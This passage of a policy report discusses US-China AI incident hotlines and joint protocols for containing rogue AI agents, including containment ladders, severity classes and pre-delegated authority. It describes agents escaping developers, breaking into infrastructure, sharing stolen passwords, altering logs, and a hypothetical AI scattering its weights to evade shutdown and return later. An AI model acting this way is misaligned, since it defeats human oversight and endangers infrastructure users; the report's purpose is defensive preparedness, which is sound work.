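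Trump and Xi met on 19 November. Xi called for closer communication and coordination to guard against AI risks and keep the technology under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The Chinese account also included a joint pledge to cooperate more on AI. The United States had not yet published its own account when NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War* appeared. Bessent later described an understanding that humans would stay involved in military decisions, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks included it.

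Two days before the summit, EconoTimes reported that public statements did not specify who would staff the channel, which incidents would qualify or what either side should do after an alert. The reports from Shenzhen do not provide these details either. By the end of November 2026, both governments had publicly committed to a channel, but neither appears to have published anything a duty officer could use. The leaders were next expected to meet at the G20 summit in Miami in December, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

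### Two designs from one think tank

IAPS has published two compatible designs. Elmgren and Koh describe a voluntary channel for urgent technical messages, with no enforceable commitments. Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, describe a standing dialogue in which the two governments would agree on definitions, routinely share information, write notification procedures and review incidents afterwards.

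| Link | Who answers | What triggers a call | How fast | Do technical staff speak directly? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US-Soviet hotline, with the 1971 agreement | Operators, who deliver messages to the head of government | An unexplained nuclear incident that could lead to war | Immediately | No provision for it |
| US-China defence link | Defence ministries | No shared definition for AI | 48 hours' notice, by Elmgren and Koh's account | No AI specialists |
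| Channel agreed in September 2026 | Not published | "AI incidents", not defined | Promptly, according to Bessent | Not published |
| Elmgren and Koh | Foreign ministries, with an AI testing body and a regulator | An AI incident that endangers life or property and needs an urgent, large-scale response | Faster than existing lines, with no fixed deadline | Yes |
| Godek and Elmgren | A coordinating group with specialist subgroups | For the dialogue to define | For the dialogue to set | Yes, in the subgroups |

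The dialogue could write the rules, but officials who meet a few times a year can't answer calls around the clock. If there is a hotline but no dialogue, someone may answer, but the two sides won't have agreed on what the caller's words mean. Elmgren and Koh therefore suggest placing the hotline inside or next to the dialogue.

In Elmgren and Koh's main option, the US State Department would lead the American side of the hotline, with support from the centre that tests AI models for the government. The State Department already runs the American end of a nuclear risk reduction centre, and the testing centre's staff know the developers. China's foreign ministry would work with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's main AI regulator, which could take a message to technical experts without first sending it to political leaders.

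The American testing centre is a weak point because it has a small budget and no permanent leader. Unless it gets enough staff to answer at all hours, a Chinese engineer with an urgent question might reach a diplomat who can't answer it and has to call back.

Elmgren and Koh prefer civilian agencies because political disputes tend to disrupt military contacts first. Godek and Elmgren take the military maritime agreement as their model. They see it as evidence that rivals can sustain a dialogue if meetings are regular, the scope is narrow and both sides benefit. They would also include military cybersecurity officials and industry representatives. A workable compromise would be for civilians to answer the emergency line and the military to handle the dialogue, so that engineers can still talk to each other if a defence meeting is cancelled.

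In practice, trade officials may end up in charge. According to an analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai, which cites Reuters, trade negotiators now do most of the coordination on AI between the two governments because they have the most frequent and stable contact. The analysis predicts that the talks will lean towards export controls as a result. Trade officials would probably answer a hotline call, but they might also bring the dispute that derailed the Geneva meeting into the conversation.

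In *US, China plan AI incident channel*, VOA asked several American analysts what might trigger a call. Paul Triolo, of the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, suggested an autonomous agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the channel to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

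In the running example, Triolo's trigger would apply as soon as the agent entered the electricity company's network. Elmgren and Koh's definition would probably apply later, when the agent reached the control systems and endangered the supply, and Chan's perhaps only when the power went off. Triolo's trigger gives the governments the most time, but it could lead to a call every time an agent submits a form on the wrong website. The two governments could report such cases in routine written notices and telephone only if the agent is still active or has reached critical systems.

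Elmgren and Koh propose three tiers of use, based on the Frontier Model Forum's distinction between sharing information, reporting incidents and responding to them. Regular non-emergency messages would keep the staff in practice. Governments would not use the channel for attacks clearly traced to a state or for arguing over blame. These limits seem right, provided that governments interpret "clearly" strictly, because an escaped agent can look like a state's hackers in the first hours, when the two sides most need to talk.

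Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, told VOA that both leaders should hear quickly about an incident affecting nuclear command systems or similarly critical infrastructure. Engineers could also contact each other directly, so that they could start containment and isolate machines without waiting for a president while officials briefed the leaders.

Both IAPS designs are bilateral. Elmgren and Koh argue that the United States and China lead in AI and that a small group is easier to coordinate. But an emergency can involve other countries. OpenAI's agent broke into an Australian portal, and in the original example the developer, cloud provider and electricity company are in three countries. A bilateral line needs at least an agreement on who will warn the other countries involved.

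### Could a thin channel prevent a war?

Supporters of hotlines mainly worry about misunderstanding. Christopher LaRoche, writing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, asked how Beijing or Washington would assure the other that it wasn't attacking deliberately if AI agents got into sensitive infrastructure. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* reports that he nonetheless called an AI hotline a possible "step in the right direction". Similarly, according to a text from Tsinghua University in Beijing, each country could easily mistake AI-enabled cyber incidents for intentional escalation, so the two should keep talking even while they compete.

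The other argument for a channel is that it costs little and can be expanded. The 1963 memorandum defined no triggers, and the 1971 agreement added them eight years later. Elmgren and Koh want their channel to allow for wider scope and membership later. According to VOA, Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former National Security Council official, thinks the limited results of the September summit may be close to the most that current relations allow. He still sees value in talks that help each government understand the risks.

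Growth is far from guaranteed, and with AI there may not be eight years for it. By the end of November, neither the May promise of a protocol nor the September promise of a channel had led to a public procedure. A channel that exists only on paper may also make officials feel they have dealt with the problem.

The events of 1999, 2022 and 2023 give good reason to doubt that governments will answer a hotline call. One partial remedy is to let technical staff exchange messages without ministerial approval, so that answering doesn't look like a diplomatic concession. Another is to send a written warning even if nobody acknowledges it, because engineers can still use it when their minister has refused the call.

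Governments may hide embarrassing incidents. The Soviet Union said nothing publicly about the Chernobyl nuclear accident in April 1986 until a Swedish power station had detected the fallout two days later. A government could be just as reluctant to admit that one of its leading AI companies had lost control of an agent, particularly to the rival that the company is trying to beat.

Governments have less reason to keep an incident secret when the other side is likely to find out anyway and may think it was deliberate. A hotline should therefore work best when an agent has already reached the other country's systems, and worst when it has escaped but is still hidden in the country it escaped in. Governments probably won't volunteer many warnings in the second case. The 1971 agreement made notification compulsory, but only for incidents that could lead to nuclear war. An equally narrow duty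 might be acceptable for AI, for instance one that applies when an operator can't stop an agent and it has reached the other country's infrastructure.

Each government may worry that the other will use a hotline to spy. Some American supporters of the wider US-China AI dialogue do hope to gain intelligence from it. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports former US officials' view that safety talks give Washington valuable insight into Beijing's advances and vulnerabilities. This may persuade sceptics in Washington, but it is also what a suspicious official in Beijing would expect. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, told the Los Angeles Times that the Chinese naturally see American proposals to limit a capability as "a trap".

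Chinese officials and commentators have other suspicions. In September 2026, Asia Times (2026) reported a view among state media and commentators that Washington wanted AI talks because it feared losing its lead. After the Shenzhen summit, Cui Fan, a professor at the University of International Business and Economics in Beijing, said that the United States seemed to want to manage risks jointly while keeping its technological advantage (Global Times, *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties*, 2026). Trump had given him grounds for this at a press conference that week, when he supported joint safeguards but added that "Whoever wins SI wins".

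In Xinhua's *Xi says China, U.S. have more reasons to cooperate than compete* (2026), Xi urges the two countries to draw on each other's strengths in AI instead of guarding against each other. That would suit China, which wants fewer restrictions on chips, but an incident line doesn't require either country to stop guarding against the other. Washington tightened its chip rules on 16 November, and Xi still called for closer communication on AI three days later.

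Limiting what governments may share over a hotline to a short list of facts, like the one suggested for safety institutes, would make spying harder. The list could also include the accounts the agent has stolen and any weaknesses in the victim's network that the victim must close at once. Some leakage is unavoidable, since even a bare warning reveals that a developer's controls have failed, but that would probably come out during the attack anyway.

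The sceptics' objections are strong reasons for neither government to base its defences on the other's help, but weaker reasons to have no hotline. If Beijing doesn't answer, Washington loses perhaps half an hour of a few officials' time and can continue what it was already doing. A false message is more dangerous because it could, for example, persuade a power company to shut down healthy machines. Recipients should therefore check each claim against their own logs before acting on it.

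### The call before the call

Triolo told VOA that the US and Chinese governments would first need domestic systems requiring major AI companies to report serious incidents, and would then have to agree on a threshold for telling each other. Elmgren and Koh also find domestic reporting underdeveloped in both countries, but they would start work on a channel between the governments now because domestic systems could take too long to mature.

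Suppose the developer discovers the escape at 13:55 and phones its government by 14:55, within the one-hour deadline suggested earlier for first warnings. Officials take half an hour to check the message and 20 minutes to translate and send it, and their Chinese counterparts need another hour to find the right engineers at the electricity company. The engineers get the warning at 16:45, less than three hours after the discovery. If the developer noticed the escape as soon as the attack began, and the attackers needed the same 13 hours to gain administrator access as the agents at Hugging Face, the engineers would have about ten hours left.

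The times are invented, but they show which delays a better hotline could shorten. If the developer took all 15 days that California's law normally allows, even a perfect hotline between the capitals would cut only a few minutes from the wait. If the developer noticed the escape as slowly as OpenAI noticed the Medicare breach, the call could come weeks late.

Weak reporting would also make it hard to answer another government's questions. Suppose the agents had attacked a Chinese company in July instead of Hugging Face, and Beijing had asked on 14 July whether they were American. US officials could have phoned every leading developer, and all of them, including OpenAI, might have said no. OpenAI did not recognise the agents as its own until 20 July, so an honest American denial would have proved false within a week and given Beijing reason to doubt the next one.

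Officials on the hotline should distinguish between "no developer has recognised this agent yet" and "this agent is not ours". They should also say which companies they have asked and when they will call again. If the agent runs on a model whose weights anyone can download, there may be no developer with records to check, and the governments may be unable to establish who started it. They can still exchange the network addresses it is using.

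The link to a foreign government could discourage companies from reporting to their own. An American developer may be less candid with the US government if it expects its report to reach China, where it has competitors, and a Chinese developer has the same worry about the United States. Each government could promise its companies in advance that it will send only the permitted facts abroad during an emergency and will tell the company what it has sent.

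## Response protocols

A response protocol lets organizations decide how they will respond before an emergency, when people have time to argue about it. In the running example, once the warning reaches the electricity company, its engineers could lock the stolen accounts, disconnect the control systems, or wait until they know more. The cloud provider and the developer also have choices, and some of these conflict. If the cloud provider wipes a rented machine, for instance, the developer may never find out where the agent went next.

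### What the parties settle beforehand

Each party needs a task that it can start without further explanation. The developer would stop its own runs and list every account, address and file it can link to the agent. The cloud provider would isolate the rented machines, and the electricity company would check its logins and prepare to run the grid by hand. An AI safety institute could advise on what the model can do. The protocol should assign these tasks to roles that are staffed around the clock, because a named engineer may be on holiday.

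Some measures undermine others if they are taken at the wrong time. If the parties revoke stolen passwords one at a time, the agent may notice and use the remaining ones to hide, so the parties should agree on an exact time and revoke them all at once. They should also disconnect a machine from the network and copy its working memory before switching it off, because that memory may hold the agent's latest instructions and is lost when the power goes off.

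The protocol should also state what evidence is enough for each measure. AI developers already make promises in a suitable form, which Holden Karnofsky called "if-then commitments". If a model has capability X, the developer must have safeguards Y in place. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026), a revised version of *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk*, proposes that Chinese regulators require such promises. A joint protocol might say that if the developer's and the cloud provider's logs both show the agent on a rented machine, the provider isolates that machine within ten minutes. Two duty officers can check this condition quickly, but they would have to discuss whether an incident counts as "a serious threat".

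A cloud provider can isolate a machine before anyone knows whose agent is on it, but measures that affect other countries need more evidence about the source. RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes a simulated cyberattack by rogue AI agents in which attribution emerged as a key need for shaping the international response.

Companies don't always keep promises of this kind. Zhang and colleagues report that eight of the twenty companies that promised at a 2024 summit in Seoul to publish safety frameworks had not done so. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause development if its safety measures were inadequate. A joint protocol should therefore require its members to give notice, say six months, before they leave.

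A cloud provider that isolates machines loses income and may have to compensate its customers, while most of the benefit goes to companies it has never dealt with. It will tend to act late unless somebody else pays. A fund that all the member companies pay into could reimburse anyone who follows the protocol in good faith, even after a false alarm. This would probably work better than having the agent's developer promise to pay, because a developer that expects an unlimited bill has a reason to keep quiet about a rogue agent. Cutting off a region's network could cost more than any such fund would hold, and governments would presumably have to cover most of that cost.

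### The ladder of containment

| Measure | Who can do it | What they need from others | What harm it causes | Can they undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revoke credentials | Whoever issued or accepts them | A list of the accounts the agent has used | Legitimate users and programs lose access | Yes, by issuing new credentials |
| Stop the run | The developer, on computers it controls | Nothing, unless copies are running elsewhere | Lost work and possibly lost evidence | Yes, by restarting from a saved version |
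| Isolate the system | The machine's owner or the cloud provider | Addresses, and the customer's consent or a contract that makes it unnecessary | Services on those machines stop | Yes, by reconnecting after checks |
| Shut down the computers | The data centre's operator, or the company that powers it | Confirmation of which machines the agent uses | Other customers' services may fail, and the contents of memory disappear | Mostly, though some data may not come back |
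| Cut off part of a network | Network operators, probably on a government's orders | Neighbouring operators that close the other routes | Payments, hospitals and the responders' own messages may fail | The connection, but not the harm in the meantime |

The first two measures do the least harm but are not enough if the agent has shared other passwords, as OpenAI's agents did in July, or copied itself elsewhere.

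A machine's owner can isolate it by blocking its connections but leave it running, so that the agent can't reach other systems and investigators can still study the agent. This is simple with a rented server. But when an electricity company isolates its control systems, its own operators also lose remote control, and somebody has to drive to the substations. The company should send staff there as soon as it receives a warning, before it knows whether it will need them.

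Many cloud services automatically restart a failed program on another machine, so an operator who turns off one computer may only move the agent. The operator has to disable the automatic restart before shutting the computer down. It also has to refuse new rentals from the accounts the agent controls.

The last measure does much more harm than the others because a network carries everyone's traffic. It can also stop the developer and the cloud provider from communicating when they need to compare logs. A protocol that includes this measure should give the main parties another way to talk, such as satellite phones.

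Responders can take a severe measure without trying the milder ones first. If an agent is copying its weights to an outside server, the cloud provider should isolate the machines immediately and leave the passwords to others. The best starting point is usually the mildest measure that would still work if the agent had spread as far as responders fear. Who may order each measure is a separate question, and it is harder to answer for the more severe ones.

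### Matching the measures to the severity

Gruetzemacher gives the most complete guidance on how far to escalate a response. He distinguishes adversarial (deliberate) from accidental loss of control, and adds three severity classes for cases where people can still regain control.

| Class | When it applies | Measures for deliberate loss of control | Measures for accidental loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
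| 0 | The incident doesn't justify significant restrictions on critical infrastructure | Closer monitoring; isolating particular systems; countermeasure AI | Automatic kill switches; sandboxes; points at which a person must approve |
| 1 | It justifies significant restrictions | Splitting or shutting down networks; denying the AI computing power; a coordinated international response | Emergency shutdowns by regulators; splitting national networks; emergency controls on computing |
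| 2 | It justifies widespread emergency shutdowns | Shutting down power and production, despite catastrophic harm | Shutdowns in several countries at once; disconnecting infrastructure across borders |

All the measures target things an AI needs to operate worldwide. Gruetzemacher lists data centres, networks, autonomous robots, production and power, roughly in order of how much their loss would harm people. Class 0 measures affect at most one data centre. Class 1 measures mainly target data centres, networks and robots. Class 2 measures also target power and production, and could disrupt medicine, food and water for billions of people.

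His circuit-breakers for accidental cases can reset quickly, because the problem should end once the systems no longer affect each other. If a circuit-breaker fails, it should leave the system disconnected. When OpenAI's automatic stop failed in September, the run continued.

In adversarial cases, more drastic steps need authorisation from more senior people, and responders keep each measure in place until they have verified that the threat is gone. Gruetzemacher divides these cases into four situations by how capable the AI is and how deeply it has established itself. A capable system that has just escaped may still depend on a few identifiable computers, which gives responders a short window to act. A swarm of much weaker agents may be harder to remove if they have copied themselves onto consumer devices that no authority controls. The worst case is a capable system that is already entrenched.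 The fourth situation is a nuisance that resists shutdown but lacks the ability or access to do much about it.

Accidental cases range from a fast chain reaction, like a sudden stock market crash, to a gradual loss of control over years as people forget how to run things themselves. A duty officer can respond to the chain reaction, but no emergency protocol will do much about the gradual loss.

Gruetzemacher acknowledges that responders may not know at first whether a loss of control is deliberate. A cautious protocol would let the automatic circuit-breakers trip in either case but prevent them from resetting until someone had ruled out an adversary.

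To choose between classes of measures, Gruetzemacher suggests treating a class as justified once the damage from the incident exceeds roughly what the measures themselves would cause. This keeps the response in proportion, but if responders count only the damage so far, they will wait too long to act against an AI that is spreading quietly. Suppose cutting off a region's network would cost $1 billion and the AI has done $50 million of damage. There is a 10% chance that it will go on to do $40 billion more, and the cut has a 50% chance of preventing that. On average, the cut would prevent $2 billion of damage (0.1 × 0.5 × $40 billion), so it is worthwhile even though the damage so far is only a twentieth of its cost. For Class 2, Gruetzemacher does weigh the damage from the measures against the threat, and responders should do the same for the lower classes.

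The classes also measure harm to infrastructure, not how many parties have to agree. In the running example, responders might only need to isolate a handful of machines and lock some accounts. No significant infrastructure would go down, yet three companies in three countries would have to cooperate. Gruetzemacher's table lists a coordinated international response only from Class 1 upwards, but a joint protocol needs one for much smaller incidents.

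### The Chinese system

China's Emergency Response Law, which covers far more than AI, divides emergency work into four phases. Officials first try to prevent emergencies and prepare for them, then watch for danger and issue warnings, then deal with the emergency and rescue people, and finally restore services and rebuild. The 2025 guide for generative AI services follows the same phases and sorts incidents into ten categories and four levels of severity.

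Zhang and colleagues suggest measures for each phase of a catastrophic AI emergency. Developers would set thresholds for dangerous capabilities in advance and open channels to the authorities. Computing providers would then help watch for signs that a rogue AI was copying itself. Once an emergency began, the developer would restrict access to the model, even for its own staff, and the providers would suspend access to the hardware. The developer could also call in outside experts it had vetted beforehand. Zhang and colleagues cite Google's decision in February 2024 to pause Gemini's generation of images of people as a precedent for restricting a model, although that problem was much milder and Google could fix it alone.

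The researchers focus mostly on prevention, so they say little about containment. They compare their proposals to building codes that prevent fires, rather than to fire escapes. Gruetzemacher focuses on containment, so the two schemes complement each other. An official can use the Chinese phases to identify what stage the response has reached and Gruetzemacher's classes to judge how drastic the next measure should be.

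The American and Chinese severity scales don't match. A joint protocol can avoid most of the translation between them by specifying which measures to take. An American and a Chinese duty officer can both act on a request to isolate certain machines without agreeing on whether the incident is level 2 or Class 1.

Chinese officials have already used the four phases for natural disasters and epidemics, so many of them know whom to call. But Zhang and colleagues note that China's AI rules mainly address harmful content and ordinary security problems. In early 2026 regulators moved quickly to restrict OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, at state-owned enterprises and government agencies because of worries about data security. That suggests they can quickly get an unwanted product out of state offices, but an office could not get rid of a rogue AI just by no longer using it.

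### Three last resorts

Some measures would go beyond the top of the ladder by acting on the whole world at once. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), a RAND paper that Gruetzemacher peer-reviewed, examined three that the United States might carry out alone and at short notice. Vermeer assumed that the AI had spread around the world, or was about to, and posed an imminent catastrophic threat.

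The first is a countermeasure AI, and Vermeer describes two kinds. "Digital vermin" would copy themselves onto as many machines as possible and use up the computing power the rogue needs. A "hunter/killer" AI would find and delete the rogue. Both would have to be very good at breaking into computers. The hunter would also need enough independence to beat an unconstrained opponent while staying under human control, and Vermeer suspects these requirements may be incompatible. A built-in kill switch would let people end the operation, but the rogue might find it and use it first. The hunter's main advantage is that its owners could give it entire data centres, while the rogue would have to steal its computing power.

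Vermeer thinks such tools are more likely to work than his other two options, though they remain highly speculative. Gruetzemacher's table puts countermeasure AI in the mildest class, but elsewhere he assigns Vermeer's versions to Class 1 and suggests that they would be more useful for clearing up after containment. Scale may explain the difference. A program that searches one company's servers with permission is far less drastic than one that breaks into computers worldwide, and only the first belongs on the lower rungs.

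In theory, a global internet shutdown would stop a rogue AI's copies from spreading or coordinating. But no single organisation controls the routes traffic takes, and most of the largest network operators are probably outside the United States. Responders could instead disable DNS, the internet's address lookup, but a capable AI could use numerical addresses directly. Physically disconnecting the main links would take thousands of people at hundreds of sites in many countries, and some traffic would still get through by satellite or private cable. Even a successful shutdown would only contain the AI. People would then have to remove it without the internet, which they also depend on for finance, public safety and much of industry.

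The most extreme option is a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse. A nuclear weapon detonated in space sends out a pulse that can damage electronics on the ground. Vermeer estimates that each detonation would produce a strong enough field over only about 100,000 square kilometres. Covering the contiguous United States would take 50 to 100 detonations, and covering even a tenth of the world's roughly 150 million square kilometres of land would take about 150.

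Nobody knows how well a nuclear electromagnetic pulse would work against a rogue AI. A windowless building with metal siding weakens the pulse's field about tenfold, and large data centres may be similarly protected. The power grid is more exposed, so the pulse could harm the people fighting the AI more than the AI itself. Unless they were told beforehand, other nuclear powers would see what looked exactly like a first strike and might retaliate. Vermeer considers it extremely unlikely that all the conditions for using the pulse would be met.

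He suggests using AI tools first, then an internet shutdown, and the pulse only if everything else fails. A shutdown would also stop these tools from moving between machines, so they would need to be on the right ones beforehand.

These options do badly in the earlier calculation because they would cause enormous harm and would probably fail. Vermeer concludes that preventing such a crisis is the top priority. He also argues that partners who had planned together could take many quick local and national measures instead of a single global one. His study can't show how well those would work, because he deliberately considered only what one country could do alone. But the weakness of the solo options is a good reason to prepare joint ones.

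### Could existing institutions fill the gap?

Countries can take years to negotiate a treaty. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the London think tank Chatham House, proposes that governments draft agreements now and adopt them when a crisis makes refusal too damaging. A US-led draft on phasing down hydrofluorocarbons, a family of greenhouse gases, was ready years before countries agreed on the Kigali Amendment in 2016. A similar draft for AI would settle the main obligations and leave out details that depend on the crisis. Governments could then choose the parts they needed and rely on existing bodies to enforce them.

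Some response arrangements would not need a treaty. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial authorities, could extend its crisis arrangements to market shocks caused by AI. The UN's Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies could write protocols for AI incidents that cross borders. The network of AI safety institutes could host rapid-response teams, starting with allied countries that already share intelligence. Governments would have to give the institutes a formal role in crises and fund it. Each organisation could then respond to crises within its mandate without waiting for states to negotiate.

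The case for standing arrangements rests on earlier crises. Wilkinson and colleagues argue that the response to the 2008 financial crisis succeeded partly because capable institutions already existed and all the major powers suffered. In the Covid-19 pandemic, the World Health Organization had no means of enforcement, and governments blamed each other and competed for vaccines. A rogue AI emergency could easily resemble the pandemic more than the financial crisis. In the running example, one country's company has harmed another country's power supply, so the second country has someone to blame from the start.

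The main objection is that none of these organisations can order a cloud provider to switch off a machine. Wilkinson and colleagues concede much of this, saying that international institutions are short of enforcement power and technical capacity, and that private companies increasingly control access to the most advanced computing. They also consider current conditions highly unfavourable for crisis protocols between companies.

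The Financial Stability Board can't command banks, so it works through the national authorities that regulate them. An international AI body would need similar partners with legal power over data centres, and many countries have not yet created such authorities. Without them, a new protocol might put the right people in contact but fail to get the machines running the agent shut down.

Contracts could close part of this gap. A cloud provider could write into its terms that it may suspend any customer's machines when the protocol's evidence condition is met. It could then act without an international order, and its government could back the terms with law. International bodies would keep the contact lists, agree on common wording and record who had done what. This is a smaller role for them than Chatham House has in mind. The arrangement also wouldn't help where a company refuses to act and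 the government won't compel it.

Much of the Chatham House programme is also meant for the period after a crisis, when governments may be willing to agree on lasting rules. The drafts could be very useful then, but a suspension clause and a working phone number would probably help more in the first 13 hours.

### Standing down

Responders have to start preserving evidence while they are still containing the agent, because containment can destroy it. Before anyone wipes a machine, its owner should copy the disk and, if possible, the working memory. The owner should keep the copies offline, because OpenAI's later agents regained access in July using material that earlier ones had left in an internal store. The electricity company may not want to hand its records to a developer it might sue. An independent investigator could hold both sides' evidence and answer urgent technical questions from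 either.

The parties then have to look for remaining copies. Gruetzemacher calls this step threat neutralisation. He imagines an AI that splits its weights across many household devices and leaves behind a small program that monitors the news. When the news suggests people are relaxing their precautions, the program reassembles the AI, which has learned from its first failure. He admits that a model scattered like this might run very slowly. A more ordinary danger is that the responders find no weights but overlook a stolen password, or instructions left for other agents on how to get back in.

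Responders can estimate the risk that a copy of the AI remains, though they can never prove that none does. If there is a 50% chance that a dormant copy exists, and a search would find it 90% of the time, a search that finds nothing lowers the chance to 0.05 ÷ 0.55, or about 9%. A second search that finds nothing lowers it to about 1%, but only if the two searches' errors are unrelated. The second team should therefore use different tools and, ideally, work for a different organisation.

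Gruetzemacher recommends restarting systems in a "safe mode" with limited functions until the checks are complete. If doubt remains, the owners can replace the hardware, which gives nearly complete confidence but is very expensive. For a few rented machines, however, replacement is cheap, and the cloud provider should do it. Leaving the containment in place indefinitely would also work, though he doubts anyone would choose this unless the damage had been close to existential.

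Services will have to come back before every check is finished, because containment does more harm the longer it lasts. Gruetzemacher accepts that recovery can begin once the AI is contained. The responders could restore one part of the network, watch it for a day and then move on to the next. Hospitals and water supplies should come first even if they are harder to check, with extra monitoring to compensate. If the agent reappears, the protocol should let the operators disconnect the affected part again without a new declaration.

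The protocol must also specify who may declare the emergency over. The developer will want to restart its business and the cloud provider will want its customers back, so neither should decide alone. The duty panel that declared the emergency is the natural choice. It should first hear from every affected party, and the members who ran the containment should not be the only ones to judge whether it worked. The electricity company should still decide when to reconnect its own control systems.

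Ending an emergency should take more agreement than starting one, since lifting containment too early could waste the effort. But if every member had to agree to end it, one government could keep a rival's network closed indefinitely. To avoid this, the parties could let any cut that affects the general public lapse after, say, six hours unless the panel renewed it, while keeping machines known to have carried the agent isolated until somebody had cleared or replaced them.

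After an emergency, the parties should investigate what went wrong. Zhang and colleagues recommend the "blameless postmortem", common in the software industry, in which investigators look for failures without punishing the people involved, so that those closest to the incident speak openly. A company can promise its engineers that it won't punish them, but it can't promise that a court or a foreign government won't, so the protocol should specify beforehand who will see the engineers' statements.

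## Who may act without asking first

A response protocol sets out the measures the parties can take against a rogue AI, but someone still has to approve each one. If every principal must agree first, getting approval could take up most of the 13 hours in which the agents at Hugging Face gained administrator access. Pre-delegated authority, which is permission given in advance, removes some of this delay.

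### How long five approvals take

Suppose a measure in the running example needs the consent of five principals: the developer, the cloud provider, the electricity company and two governments. Each takes two hours on average to reply, independently of the others. The reply times follow an exponential distribution, so many replies come quickly but a few take far longer than two hours.

If an official asks the five principals one at a time, getting all their replies takes 10 hours on average, with a 22% chance of taking more than 13. Asking everyone at once is much faster. With five principals preparing replies, the first reply arrives after an average of 2/5 of an hour, the next after another 2/4, and so on until the last, which takes another two hours. All five replies therefore take an average of 2 × (1/5 + 1/4 + 1/3 + 1/2 + 1), or about 4.6 hours, and the first three take about 1.6.

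Principals can also refuse. If each of five principals independently agrees with probability 0.9, all five agree only 59% of the time (0.9⁵), but at least three agree 99% of the time.

| Rule | Average wait for the replies | Chance of approval |
|---|---|---|
| All five, asked in turn | 10 hours | 59% |
| All five, asked at once | 4.6 hours | 59% |
| Any three of the five, asked at once | 1.6 hours | 99% |

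A quorum of three needs three principals to agree. One of the first three to reply may refuse, so the third agreement comes slightly later than the third reply, after about 1.9 hours on average.

In a real emergency the principals' decisions would probably not be independent. Suppose they all read the same ambiguous logs and, in the extreme case, either all approve or all refuse. The chance of unanimous approval then rises to 90%, and the chance of reaching a quorum falls to 90%. A quorum therefore helps when one principal is stubborn or absent, but not when they all share the same doubt.

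Shared intelligence also weakens the protection against false alarms. If five principals judge independently and each would wrongly approve 10% of false alarms, three or more would approve the same false alarm in fewer than 1 in 100 cases. If all five rely on one government's intelligence report, that could rise to 1 in 10. At least one of the principals who approve should therefore have its own evidence.

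A single cause can also delay all five principals at once, such as a public holiday or the agent taking down an email service they all use.

### Six ways to decide

The table lists six designs, with illustrative time limits. The duty panel, a small group drawn from the companies and governments, declares the emergency.

| Design | Conditions | Limits | Expiry | Later review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
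| Unanimous consent | The measure would seriously affect the public | Only the measure in the request | 6 hours, unless the duty panel renews it | Public report |
| Quorum | The panel has declared an emergency, and one approving party has its own evidence | Nothing inside the systems of a party that refused | 24 hours | Members see the votes and the reasons |
| Consent unless someone objects in time | Every party has acknowledged the request | Measures that are easy to undo; one objection stops them | 12 hours, then a quorum must agree | The panel checks whether objectors had enough time |
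| Each party over its own systems | The party has reason to think the agent has reached them | Its own machines and accounts; it must keep the evidence | None, but it tells the others within an hour | Only if the measure harmed others |
| Joint duty officer | The panel has declared an emergency, and two parties' logs show the agent on a machine | Listed measures, on systems whose owners have enrolled them | 2 hours, unless the panel confirms | The panel within a day, an outsider within a month |
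| Automatic trigger | A signal that rarely has an innocent cause, such as use of a decoy password | One machine, account or training run | A person checks within 30 minutes and decides | Monthly count of false alarms |

Much of the work in the first hour needs no joint decision. The cloud provider can isolate its machines and the electricity company can lock its accounts, if their contracts and internal rules let the staff on duty do so. The main drawback is that one party can spoil another's plan, for example by revoking a password too early. A party that can safely wait a few minutes should warn the others first.

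A quorum has limited power because no government will let three outsiders authorise work inside its data centres. Quorums suit decisions about things the parties share, such as exactly when they all revoke passwords.

NATO diplomats already use the third design, which they call a silence procedure. Its speed is predictable, but a short deadline can pass before the people being consulted have a chance to object. With the reply times in the model, a principal who wants to object has a 22% chance of doing so within half an hour and a 63% chance within two hours. The method is safe only for measures that a late objector can reverse.

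A joint duty officer could act within minutes on machines that belong to several companies. Each owner would have to grant the officer this authority, probably through a contract, and it would cover only the systems the owners had enrolled, so the officer could not act against an agent that moved to any other machine.

### Power cuts, trading halts and nuclear weapons

Electricity grid operators already have much of the authority that a joint duty officer would need. If demand exceeds supply for too long, generators disconnect to avoid damage, and a blackout can spread across a region within minutes. NERC, which sets reliability standards for the North American grid, therefore requires transmission operators to keep their areas stable by acting themselves or instructing others. Recipients must follow these instructions unless doing so is physically impossible or would violate safety, equipment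 or legal requirements. Operators' emergency plans must provide for cutting off customers in time to contain an emergency, and automatic relays cut off more if the grid's frequency keeps falling.

On 14 August 2003, a blackout affected about 50 million people after operators in Ohio did not cut demand in time. A US-Canadian task force found in its final report that dropping 1,500 megawatts around Cleveland and Akron could have prevented it. The task force recommended protecting operators from lawsuits and retaliation if they cut power under approved guidelines. A duty officer for AI emergencies would need the same protection, because someone who expects to lose their job for acting is unlikely to act, even with permission.

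An emergency power cut can be justified and still do serious harm. In February 2021, Texas grid operators cut power to customers when the grid's frequency had been dangerously low for more than four minutes. After nine minutes, generators could have started to disconnect. The operators saved the grid, but millions of people lost power in freezing weather, many of them for days, and at least 210 people died during the storm.

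The comparison between power grids and AI is weakest on evidence. Frequency is a single number that anyone connected to the grid can measure, and a power shortage can't falsify the reading. Responders to a rogue AI would have to piece together logs from several companies, and the AI might have altered some of those logs. And no one has a grid operator's legal authority over a developer, a foreign cloud provider and an electricity company in a third country.

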